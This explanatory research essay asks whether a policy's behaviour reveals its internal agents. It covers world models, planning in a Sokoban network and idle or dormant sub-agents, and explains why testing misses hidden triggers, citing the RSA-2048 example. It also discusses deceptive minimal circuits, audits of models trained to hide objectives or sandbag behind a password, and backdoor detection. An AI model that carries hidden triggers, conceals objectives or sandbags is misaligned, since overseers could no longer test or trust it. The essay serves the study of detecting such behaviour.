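- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator must keep what it needs from the first.
- Storing information is costly, so *M* holds as little as possible.
- *Y* can set many different decision problems. Whenever two values of *X* justify different beliefs about the system, some *Y* makes different decisions optimal.

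Under these conditions, *M* is isomorphic to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the system's states after seeing *X*.

For example, suppose a bag is equally likely to contain two-thirds red balls or one-third red balls. The regulator sees three balls drawn with replacement. Later, someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if the bag is the mostly red one, at a price of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The probability that the bag is mostly red is 8/9 after three red balls, 2/3 after two, 1/3 after one and 1/9 after none. For any two of these probabilities, there is a price at which the regulator should buy in one case and refuse in the other, so *M* must distinguish all four. But *M* must not record the order of the draws, because the order never affects a decision. It therefore stores one of four values, such as the number of red balls drawn.

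If the price were always 0.5, *M* would only need to record which colour came up more often, and it would no longer contain the full posterior. *M* has to contain the full posterior because the decisions vary, just as the agent in Richens and colleagues' result has to contain a world model because its goals vary. Unlike that agent, the regulator has to use *M*, since the second stage has no other access to the draws.

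The LessWrong user accepts this as a theorem about structure, but it proves only that a stored belief exists, not that a planner does. The second stage could be a lookup table with twelve rows, one for each combination of count and price. Real systems may also store more than the minimum. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, readers suggested applying the theorem to neural networks, for instance by treating the training data as *X*, the trained weights as *M* and later inputs as *Y*. Wentworth expected it could apply to most architectures, though someone would have to match its variables carefully to the parts of each network. One reader pointed out that real training data may not be varied enough to meet the fourth condition.

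The LessWrong user also proposes a more ambitious idea, which is to represent the whole policy as an unknown causal network with certain nodes for inputs and outputs. The user conjectures that a policy that does well under many changes to its environment must contain a simplified copy of the environment's causal network. Nobody has proved this, but a proof would directly establish something about the policy's internal structure.

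### What is missing for the planner and the values

A theorem showing that good performance requires planning would have to rule out programs that store the right choices and never compare predicted outcomes. None of the results above does this. Limiting the program's size might help, but no one has combined such a limit with Richens and colleagues' theorem to show that the remaining programs plan.

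The theorem can't reveal a policy's values, meaning what it pursues when nobody gives it instructions, because the method requires the observer to set the goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning starts from a model and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a model and finds the goal. Their method starts from a policy and a goal and finds the model.

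Some older theorems recover beliefs and a utility function together from a system's choices. But Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign both to a policy that acts purely at random. They also describe a variant of their own theorem that assumes the policy is nearly optimal according to its own world model, which may be wrong. This variant recovers that model, but the observer still has to know the goal and now also has to assume from the start that the policy contains a model.

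### What evidence of planning looks like

Researchers have found direct evidence of a planner by examining a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Developers trained the network with model-free reinforcement learning, which means they rewarded good play but didn't build in a model of the game or a search procedure.

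Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for concepts relevant to planning in a network's activations, watched plans form there, and then altered the plans to check whether the network's actions changed. They concluded that the network plans in a way that strongly resembles a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in this kind of network that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and affected them. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

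Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plans. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the grid. They inspected all 96 and found that 59 store planned routes. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right when the box reaches that square.

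To check that the network relies on these channels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the latest observation. This reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. If the planner were idle, as in program C, erasing the plan would not have affected the network's play.

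The researchers also tried to make the network take a different action by editing its plan. Across 10,000 recorded moves, editing the channels for box and player movement succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only the player-movement channels succeeded 53.2% of the time. The researchers attribute the lower rate to those channels mattering only when the player isn't pushing a box. In the study of a language model in grid worlds, by contrast, replacing the activations of a single layer did not change the model's moves.

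They then traced how the weights construct a plan. Some weights start short routes beside the boxes and targets. Others extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where a push in each direction would move a box, which is part of a transition model. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. On a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

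This understanding let the researchers get the network to solve a level on a 40-by-40 grid, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids. They multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, which kept longer plans stable.

The evidence for a planner is strong because the researchers found the plan, changed it and explained how the weights produce it. But the evidence comes from a single game, and the detailed analysis covers one trained network, in which 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained. The main findings also held in four other networks. The planner is narrower than the search process Wentworth hopes to find, because the only goals it handles are arrangements of boxes and targets.

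The evidence that the network represents values is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the route channels also act as a value function, since targets produce positive values, obstacles produce negative ones and the stronger route wins. On this basis they claim to have found a trained network that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. But the training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, and the route channels don't record route length. The network usually prefers short routes because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes is therefore a by-product of how the planner runs, and searching for a stored value would not reveal it.

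## Sub-agents that leave behaviour unchanged

Erasing the Sokoban network's plans changed its play, but erasing an idle sub-agent, such as the copy of A in program C, would not change the policy's actions. A dormant sub-agent changes those actions only at times or on inputs that nobody has observed yet.

A sub-agent may also do the policy's ordinary work. For example, a weather program's forecasts might come from a planner that has some unrelated goal and forecasts well only because people replace bad forecasters. The planner would determine everything the program does, but an observer would see only a good forecaster.

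### Why no behavioural test finds an idle sub-agent

Programs B and C get the same score from every measure of behaviour. The same is true of any policy π and its copy π⁺ with an idle sub-agent attached, so for every function *f* of behaviour,

*f*(π⁺) = *f*(π)

A tester still can't tell the two policies apart by choosing each input based on the answers so far. The first input is the same for both policies, so the first answer is the same, which makes the second input the same, and so on. The argument also covers policies that act at random, as long as the sub-agent leaves the probability of every action unchanged.

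By Bayes' rule, a record of behaviour that is equally likely with and without the sub-agent doesn't change the odds that the sub-agent is there. Someone who thinks that 5% of policies with exactly this behaviour contain an idle sub-agent should still think so after a million tests. Behaviour might be indirect evidence if idle sub-agents are more common among policies that behave in some ways than in others, but somebody would have to look inside a sample of policies and count the idle sub-agents to find out.

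Perhaps few real sub-agents are strictly idle. Programmers call code "dead code" if it runs but nothing uses its results, and they delete it cautiously because it can still affect the program. If the copy of A in program C ever divides by zero, C may crash. If the copy fills memory that the table needs, C may return the wrong action. A sub-agent that does either on some untested input is dormant.

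### How long a dormant sub-agent can stay hidden

Suppose a dormant sub-agent changes the policy's action whenever a trigger is present, and each trial independently contains the trigger with probability *p*. The chance that *N* trials all miss it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 5%, so

*N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

A tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger that occurs once in 100 trials, and about 3 million for one that occurs once in a million. By the same formula, after 10,000 trials without a change in behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p*, the chance of meeting the trigger in a trial, is below about 3 in 10,000. If users then give the policy a million inputs, it could still meet the trigger about 300 times.

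The calculation also assumes that tests resemble later use. A sub-agent that does nothing until step 10,000 will never be detected in runs of 1,000 steps, however many there are. In the discussion under Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), one reply describes a more extreme case, in which a model performs perfectly in training but acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number is public, but nobody is known to have factored it, so testers could not include the trigger. Because *p* is 0 during testing, 3/*p* is infinite and no number of tests would reveal the behaviour.

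Even when the trigger occurs, the tester has to notice that the action differs from what the policy would otherwise have done. And one strange action is poor evidence of an agent, since a single extra row in a lookup table could produce it. To argue that a planner is responsible, the tester needs to observe enough actions after the trigger to see whether they keep serving some goal as circumstances change.

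### When a hidden agent would appear "in the limit"

An idle sub-agent leaves performance the same at every time *t*. Altair's remark that a minimum derived from performance would detect a hidden agent "in the limit" is therefore false for idle sub-agents.

A dormant sub-agent can also escape detection if the actions it changes don't affect the performance measure. Suppose the measure is whether a policy reaches the end of a maze. If a sub-agent becomes active after a thousand mazes and makes the policy scratch a mark on each wall it passes, the policy's score stays the same even though its behaviour has changed.

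If the sub-agent makes performance worse, the filter may remove the policy. Suppose performance is the share of steps the policy gets right, and the filter allows a gap of 0.1 from perfection. If the policy gets every step right up to step 10,000 and a sub-agent then gets every step wrong, the policy fails the filter from step 11,112 onwards. Altair's bound covers only policies that pass, so it gives no value for this policy's agent structure. An observer learns only that the policy performs badly, which a bug would explain equally well. If the sub-agent spoils only one step in a hundred, the gap never reaches 0.1 and the policy always passes.

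Altair's remark could be right about a hidden agent that eventually *improves* performance. The policy would then meet a stricter standard than it could without the agent, and a stricter standard might imply more agent structure, though this depends on a theorem that nobody has proved.

A minimum also can't rule out a second agent once one agent accounts for the performance, and a measure of structure doesn't necessarily rise when someone attaches an idle agent. Take the score based on the number of bits needed to turn an ideal agent A into the policy and back, and suppose again that A has 10,000 bits. A wall-following rule of 100 bits scores about 0. With an idle copy of A attached, the rule scores about 0.99, because the combined program differs from A by only 100 bits. The idle agent therefore does affect the score, but the result is almost the same as if that agent were in control. Now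 attach to A itself an idle agent that adds 2,000 bits of new material. The score falls from 1 to 0.83, even though the policy now contains two agents.

### How much room an idle agent needs

A program's length limits what can be idle inside it. Suppose that a policy is *n* bits long, and that the shortest program with the same behaviour is *k* bits long. If the policy contains an idle sub-agent of *s* bits, deleting it leaves a program of *n* − *s* bits with the same behaviour. No such program is shorter than *k*, so

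*s* ≤ *n* − *k*

apart from a few bits to join up the code around the gap. If *n* is 10,500 and *k* is 10,000, an idle sub-agent can take up at most 500 bits. A complete agent of 10,000 bits wouldn't fit.

This rules out idle agents but not active ones. Program C has plenty of spare room because it contains an enormous table as well as a copy of A, and A alone would behave the same way. If A is the shortest program with that behaviour, compressing C as far as possible removes the table and leaves a planner controlling the behaviour.

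The limit is also weaker than it looks, because an idle agent can share code with an active one. Suppose the 10,000 bits include a world model and a planner, and that describing a goal takes 100 bits. A second agent can use the same planner with a different goal, so it adds only 100 bits for the goal and perhaps 20 to start the planner. Four such agents fit into the 500 spare bits. A program can also construct agents while it runs. For example, a program that tries out every program up to a certain length will run many agents and discard their outputs, even though its own code contains none of them.

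The main obstacle in practice is that *k*, like other shortest lengths, can't be computed in general. Excluding an idle agent would require proving that no much shorter program has the same behaviour, and nobody is close to such a proof for a large neural network.

### Sub-agents that do the ordinary work

Deleting unused parts can't remove an agent that produces all of a policy's behaviour. In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether requiring the policy to be efficient would remove it. He uses "daemon" for an agent that makes good predictions because this serves some goal of its own. It may, for example, have worked out that only good predictors survive. Under other conditions, it might make whatever "predictions" advance that goal.

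He asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so each gate is used at most once per input. The number of gates therefore measures both how much computation the circuit does and how long its description is. This means a small circuit can't run a huge search the way a short program can.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem would not contain a daemon. If a daemon reasons about whether it should predict well and always concludes that it should, a designer could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". This would leave only the part of the daemon that solves the problem, which is a smaller circuit and could never reach the opposite conclusion.

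He saw two difficulties in turning this into a proof. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and the useful part of the circuit may be too entangled with the rest to separate. If someone has scrambled the circuit cryptographically, no efficient procedure can turn it into a smaller one that still solves the problem. A commenter objected that the procedure doesn't need to be efficient, since the question is only whether a smaller circuit exists. That is true, but it doesn't show how to prove that one does.

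Another commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose a circuit has to predict what Christiano would say after thinking for *m* steps, where *m* varies by input. One design simulates him step by step and uses a selector to pick his answer after step *m*. A smaller design has no selector and always takes his answer after the last step. This gives the right prediction if the simulated Christiano has resolved not to change his answer after step *m* on any input that might be a test. On other inputs, he can use the extra steps for something else. The smaller circuit depends on the cooperation of an agent inside it, so choosing the smallest circuit selects for a dormant sub-agent. The example is contrived, since the problem asks for a simulation of an agent, but it shows that the reasoning that can be removed from a circuit isn't always the daemon's.

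A third commenter pointed out that humans, who are products of evolution, pursue food and friendship directly, which takes less computation than constantly working out how to leave more descendants. They keep pursuing these goals in environments where doing so no longer leads to more descendants. Christiano agreed that this was important, and said that his argument plausibly applied only to agents that do well at a task as a means to something else, not to agents that value things that tend to go with doing well.

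### Hubinger's answer

Evan Hubinger wrote his reply during research at OpenAI, with guidance from Christiano. He already accepted that the *shortest* program for a complex task might be deceptive, meaning that it performs well in training for the sake of some other goal. Many powerful optimisers are short, and most simple goals they could have are not the ones their developers want. But a deceptive program has to keep checking whether it is still in training, which takes time, so one might hope that a strong preference for fast programs would eliminate it. Hubinger argues that this isn't guaranteed:

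1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well searches for a good policy and then runs it. A likely example is "classify this image according to these training data", since machine learning is how people solve such tasks.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
3. Combine all the tasks into one big task that begins by selecting one of them at random. A circuit's average result on the set is its expected result on the big task, so the same circuit is smallest for both.
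4. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively on some input.

The circuit is as small as possible, but the policy it finds while running doesn't have to be, because pressure for efficiency on the outer search doesn't automatically apply to what that search produces.

A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't depend on what deception is or on the fact that the circuit searches, so it would work equally well for any other property of a circuit. The proof shows that two open problems are equivalent, one about a set of tasks and one about a single task. Hubinger agreed that it could be more general, but said that the details about search explain why the first two assumptions are plausible. The main disagreement is therefore about those assumptions, which the proof does little to support.

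The main objection is to the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good policy directly, but that limit doesn't apply to the smallest circuit. If efficiency removes unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also replace the search with the policy the search would have found. If there are several tasks, the circuit could identify the current one and run the policy for it.

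Hubinger replied that a table storing an answer for every task grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For a large enough set of tasks, such as finding the lowest points of many different curves, it is hard to see how a table could be smaller. The critic conceded this about tables, but expected the best circuit to be a collection of good direct methods that never learn anything. Neither has a proof, but Hubinger's position is easier to defend because one suitable set of tasks would be enough to establish it.

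In a later comment, Christiano called Hubinger's argument a reasonably convincing negative answer to his question. He then asked, more narrowly, whether a search for small circuits can itself cause deception or whether the cause is always some other search that the circuit runs. If the cause is always this inner search, developers might find a way to make it prefer small circuits too.

This question has limited practical importance. Christiano doubted that it mattered much in its own right, because almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity. A neural network of fixed size also does roughly the same amount of arithmetic on each input whatever it has learned, so ordinary training hardly rewards it for computing less.

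### Whether reading the program settles it

When behaviour can't reveal an idle sub-agent, a reader can sometimes find it by checking whether anything in the policy's code uses its output. This is easy in program C, because one line deletes the pick and nothing else refers to it, but no procedure can check this for every program.

No procedure can always tell idle sub-agents from dormant ones. Given any program P, we can build a policy that runs P for *t* steps at step *t*. If P hasn't finished, the policy takes a default action. If P has finished, the policy takes the sub-agent's pick, which we can assume always differs from the default. The sub-agent is idle if P runs for ever and dormant if P eventually halts. A procedure that could always distinguish the two could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1937. Trying inputs one after another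 will eventually expose a dormant sub-agent, but the search never ends if the sub-agent is idle.

Real machines have finite memory and run for a finite time, so in principle one can check every case, but there can be too many to check in practice. A circuit with 60 input bits has 2⁶⁰ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 37 years.

For circuits, deciding whether any input makes a sub-agent change the output is NP-complete. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the circuit with and without the sub-agent, but no known method finds such an input quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a closely related result: certifying that a single sensor or other input to a decision system never affects the best action, and so can be removed, is coNP-complete, even when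 there are only two actions and all combinations of inputs are possible. CoNP-completeness is the corresponding level of difficulty for proving that something never happens.

Simas illustrates the difference between idle and dormant parts with a trained classifier that recognises digits from images divided into sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 distinct test images, but fifteen were necessary across all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. So four of the blocks that seemed unnecessary in testing do matter, and Simas found a pair of images that proves this for each one.

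He didn't have to go through 4.3 billion images, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a range of images that all get the same prediction. To test whether a block can be removed, he only had to compare pairs of leaves with different predictions and check whether an image from one could look identical to an image from the other without that block. The general problem is still hard, but this structure makes it manageable here. Developers who want to check for idle or dormant parts therefore have a reason to build systems like this.

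Another of Simas's examples shows why testing parts one at a time can mislead. If a controller has two hazard sensors that always give the same reading, it needs only one of them, but it can't do without both. Similarly, if a policy has two identical planners and acts on whichever pick arrives first, deleting either planner leaves its behaviour unchanged. Each planner therefore looks idle, even though the two together determine every action.

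A person may also have hidden a behaviour on purpose. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and on few other inputs, and a defender who has to judge whether a particular input is the trigger. They prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, the defender can't efficiently detect some hidden behaviours in circuits, even with a complete description of the circuit. They also prove that detection is possible for more restricted kinds of function.

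One defence uses the function's outputs on random inputs to predict its output on the suspicious input, then compares the prediction with the actual output. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the share of inputs that the attacker changed times a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. If an algorithm can learn the class efficiently, the defence is efficient too. For decision trees with evenly distributed inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that takes only as long as running the tree once. All these methods need a suspicious input to test, so they can catch a dormant sub-agent when it acts but can't show that an idle one is there.

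### Blind audits of language models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

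This result is encouraging, but one model and four teams provide little evidence about success rates in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, again in two ways.

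In place of human teams, they used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
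| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Changes to the model's activations that were meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Reports from an automated tester with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Batches of varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools use another language model to produce many different prompts, without looking inside the audited model. This increases *p* in the trigger formula by making it more likely that a prompt sets off the hidden behaviour. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. One tool had the audited models write messages in the role of the user, and they wrote as invented users from Anthropic,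 so the investigator knew what to test. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

The success rate varied widely with how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against revealing it. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that they instilled these behaviours deliberately and narrowly, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that arise on their own.

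*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied a behaviour with an explicit trigger. One team trained five language models. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password was present, and the other three were harmless but had distracting quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models. It found one, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

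The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. It found the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had a hidden ability. Training can expose a dormant ability without the password because it changes the policy itself.

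These audits don't show how well anyone can find sub-agents. The researchers confirmed that every hidden behaviour appears on some inputs, but they didn't check whether a planner produces it, and a model can habitually flatter users without one. An audit for idle sub-agents would need models in which researchers had planted one and could confirm its presence, and the auditors would have to work entirely from the models' internals.

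### Whether an idle agent matters, or is one

Researchers who want to know what is inside a policy have good reason to care about an idle agent. *Defining agents*, another Dovetail page, describes the search for a formal criterion for whether a system contains an agent and where. Such a criterion would be useful because agents are dangerous and finding an agent would probably mean finding its world model and values, which people might then be able to change.

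A small change to a program could make an idle agent active. In program C, changing the one line that deletes the pick would let the planner control the program's behaviour. Further training might do the same in a neural network, since connecting a working planner is presumably much easier than building one from nothing. Two policies that behave identically now could therefore behave very differently after the same small change.

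The opposing view is that something with no influence on anything isn't an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the language model Claude about groups that act as agents, a researcher named Jan says he usually decides whether a group is an agent by asking whether it makes sense to model it as one, based on Dennett's view of when to attribute goals. The planner in C seems to fail this test, because attributing goals to it doesn't improve anyone's predictions of what C will do. There is also a risk of counting far too many things as agents. If a planner qualifies without affecting anything, it is not obvious why a copy of A stored on a disk and never run shouldn't qualify too.

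The copy in C does run, however, and produces a pick at every step, which C then deletes. An observer who sees those picks can predict them very well by attributing goals to the copy. Dennett's test therefore gives one result if the system is C and its output is C's actions, and another if the system is the copy and its output is the picks. The copy is irrelevant to explaining what C does now, but it may be the most important part of C for predicting what C might do after a modification. An observer can't use the test to choose between these boundaries, because applying it requires having already chosen one.

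## Why one policy can be described as any number of agents

Even when every sub-agent in a policy affects its actions, it may be impossible to tell from the policy's behaviour how many sub-agents there are. This depends on the aggregation rule, which is the way the sub-agents' preferences combine into one choice. Under the most familiar rule, it is always impossible.

### Adding up utilities

Suppose two sub-agents choose among three routes. The first gives the routes utilities of 10, 0 and 6, and the second gives them 0, 9 and 7. The totals are 10, 9 and 13, so a policy that maximizes the sum takes the third route. A single agent with utilities of 10, 9 and 13 would do the same. It would also match the pair if someone closed the third route, or if the choice were between gambles over the routes, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

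In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a result in the other direction. As Mongin (1994) states it, suppose that the members of a group and a planner who chooses for them all have utility functions of the standard kind, which rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The planner's utility must then have the form

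*u* = Σ *aᵢuᵢ* + *b*

where the *aᵢ* are fixed weights and *b* is a constant. Economists usually discuss this theorem as an argument about utilitarianism. For the present question, it means that a group that is as coherent as a single agent, and that respects its members' shared indifference, must be choosing by a weighted sum. Its coherence is therefore no evidence that it has only one member.

An observer can also split the same totals in other ways. The utilities 10, 9 and 13 are the sum of (10, 0, 6) and (0, 9, 7), or of (2, 5, 20) and (8, 4, −7). To describe the policy as five agents, the observer can choose any four utility functions and set the fifth to the total minus their sum.

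### Agents as probability distributions

Many policies act partly at random, and a recent theory gives a similar result for them. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. They take this from active inference, in which an agent predicts the outcomes it favours and acts to bring them about. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. They use the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of text.

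To combine several agents, Lee and colleagues take a weighted average of their utilities and convert the result back into probabilities. This gives the logarithmic pool:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) · *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ · *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ · … · *Pₙ*(*o*)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and *Z* rescales the products so that the probabilities also add up to 1. The rule suits neural networks because most language models and classifiers turn scores into probabilities at their last step by exponentiating and rescaling them. If several parts of a network each add to the scores, its output is a logarithmic pool of the parts.

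Suppose a policy produces three outcomes with probabilities *P* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and an observer wants to describe it as two equally weighted agents. The observer can choose (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) as the first agent. The second must then be proportional to *P*² divided by the first, which is (0.25/0.6, 0.09/0.2, 0.04/0.2). Rescaled to sum to 1, this is about (0.391, 0.422, 0.188).

The first agent can be any distribution that gives every outcome some probability, except *P* itself, which would make both agents copies of the whole policy. For example, if the first agent is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which strongly favours the third outcome, the second is about (0.725, 0.261, 0.014), which nearly always avoids it. Their pool is again (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

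Lee and colleagues prove that if *P* gives every outcome a positive probability, any number *n* of agents from two up can pool to *P*. This holds for every set of weights with at least two above zero, and the agents' distributions can all differ from one another and from *P*. As in the example, the proof works by choosing *n* − 1 agents freely and solving for the last. With equal weights, three agents can include (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) if the third is about (0.598, 0.388, 0.014).

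Another of their theorems starts with some members already fixed. If those members also give every outcome a positive probability, an observer can add two or more others so that the whole group pools to *P*. The fixed members can keep positive weights, so they still affect the pool. Behaviour therefore can't refute the claim that a policy contains a particular agent with an alarming goal, because some set of other members could always offset it. The exception is an agent that gives some outcome zero probability. A logarithmic pool that included this agent would also give that outcome zero probability, so observing the outcome once rules the agent out.

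These decompositions describe the same policy but imply different results if someone altered it. Removing the agent (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) from its pair would leave a policy that almost never produces the third outcome. Removing (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) from the other pair would leave one that produces it about as often as before. To test this, an experimenter would have to find a part of the policy that corresponds to the agent, and there may not be one. The theorem is about distributions and doesn't show that a policy has parts with agent structure. A spinner with sections covering 50%, 30% and 20% of a disc also has the distribution *P*, so it too factors into as many "agents" as anyone likes.

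### Requiring every member to gain

Lee and colleagues want to pick out more meaningful groups, so they also ask whether each member benefits from belonging. A member's gain is its expected utility when the group determines the outcome, minus its expected utility when it acts alone:

gain*ᵢ* = E_*P*[log *Pᵢ*] − E_*Pᵢ*[log *Pᵢ*]

In the first example, using natural logarithms, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) loses 0.110 and its partner loses 0.019, so by this standard neither benefits from forming a group.

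With only two outcomes, no group of differing agents can satisfy the requirement. If a member gives the first outcome probability *xᵢ* and the pool gives it *x*, the member gains (*x* − *xᵢ*) · log(*xᵢ*/(1 − *xᵢ*)). Suppose two equally weighted agents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The pool gives it about 0.79. Both agents favour this outcome, so the first agent gains 0.08 because it happens more often than it would under that agent alone, and the second loses 0.25 because it happens less often. If the two agents favour different outcomes, both lose. The pool always lies between its members, so the member with the most extreme preference is worse off.

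Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves, fails for any number of outcomes. It is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. Unless all the members are identical, the result is less predictable than the members are on average, and Lee and colleagues show that this makes the weighted average of the gains negative.

With three or more outcomes and a logarithmic pool, every member can gain. In the construction that shows this, the members share a favourite outcome, but each has a different second choice that the others almost rule out. The table applies this construction to two members with equal weight.

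| | Shared favourite | First member's second choice | Second member's second choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.129 |
| Second member | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.129 |
| Pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |

Each member gets its favourite outcome about 98% of the time in the group, compared with 90% alone. This gain depends on assuming that an agent alone draws its outcome at random from its own distribution. An agent that could always choose its favourite would gain nothing by joining.

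The requirement does exclude some policies. No agent gains from joining a group that chooses evenly at random, and agents that each concentrate on a different outcome can't all gain, whatever their weights. But the requirement also makes the answer depend on how finely the observer divides up the outcomes. An observer who recorded only whether the shared favourite occurred would have just two outcomes, and so would have to conclude that no group could satisfy the requirement.

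It doesn't fix the number of agents either. Lee and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their lemmas. Replacing a member with two copies of itself, each with half its weight, changes neither the pool nor any member's gain. Since gains vary continuously, the copies can be made slightly different and still gain. For example, (0.879, 0.120, 0.001) and (0.916, 0.083, 0.001) can replace the first member in the table. The pool stays the same, and the new members gain 0.150 and 0.106. The policy can now be described as three different agents who all benefit, and repeating the step gives four or any larger number.

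This is consistent with their claim to have ruled out trivial duplication, because that claim concerns near-copies of the *whole policy*. Those copies start with a gain of zero. When they move slightly apart, their weighted gains cancel to a first approximation, so typically they can't all be positive. Near-copies of a member that already has a positive gain don't have this problem.

Splitting an agent into parts can also turn a group that satisfies the requirement into one that doesn't, so whether a policy satisfies it can depend on how finely we divide the policy into agents. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent may gain from a group while one of its parts loses. For example, a person might be glad to join a hard-working team even though the part of them that wants to sleep would be worse off.

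### Benevolent and antagonistic personas

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the reported tendency for a language model to become easier to prompt into hostile behaviour after it has been trained to be helpful. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. They treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas, one of them a benevolent "Luigi", and ask what happens when Luigi's weight increases.

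Each persona has a profile *vᵢ*(*o*), defined as log *Pᵢ*(*o*) minus its average under *P*, which shows which outcomes the persona favours more or less than usual. When the weights change by small amounts Δβ*ᵢ*, the whole model's log-probabilities change by about Σ Δβ*ᵢvᵢ*. A persona is anti-aligned with Luigi if its profile correlates negatively with Luigi's.

Now suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, but the model's overall distribution must stay almost the same. Developers often impose this kind of limit in fine-tuning so that a model keeps its other abilities. Changes in the other personas' weights must then cancel most of the effect of Luigi's increase, either by giving more weight to anti-aligned personas or by giving less to others that agree with Luigi. If the weights of those that agree with Luigi can't be reduced, the weight of the anti-aligned personas has to rise.

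The general inequality behind this argument is sound, but the conditions of the special case that gives the theorem its name can't all hold. The special case assumes that Waluigi is the only anti-aligned persona and that no other persona loses weight. It concludes that Waluigi's weight must increase if the limit on change is tight enough. But the weights always add up to 1, so if Luigi and Waluigi both gain weight, some other persona has to lose it. Letting the weight come from a neutral persona, such as one that gives every outcome the same probability, would repair the argument.

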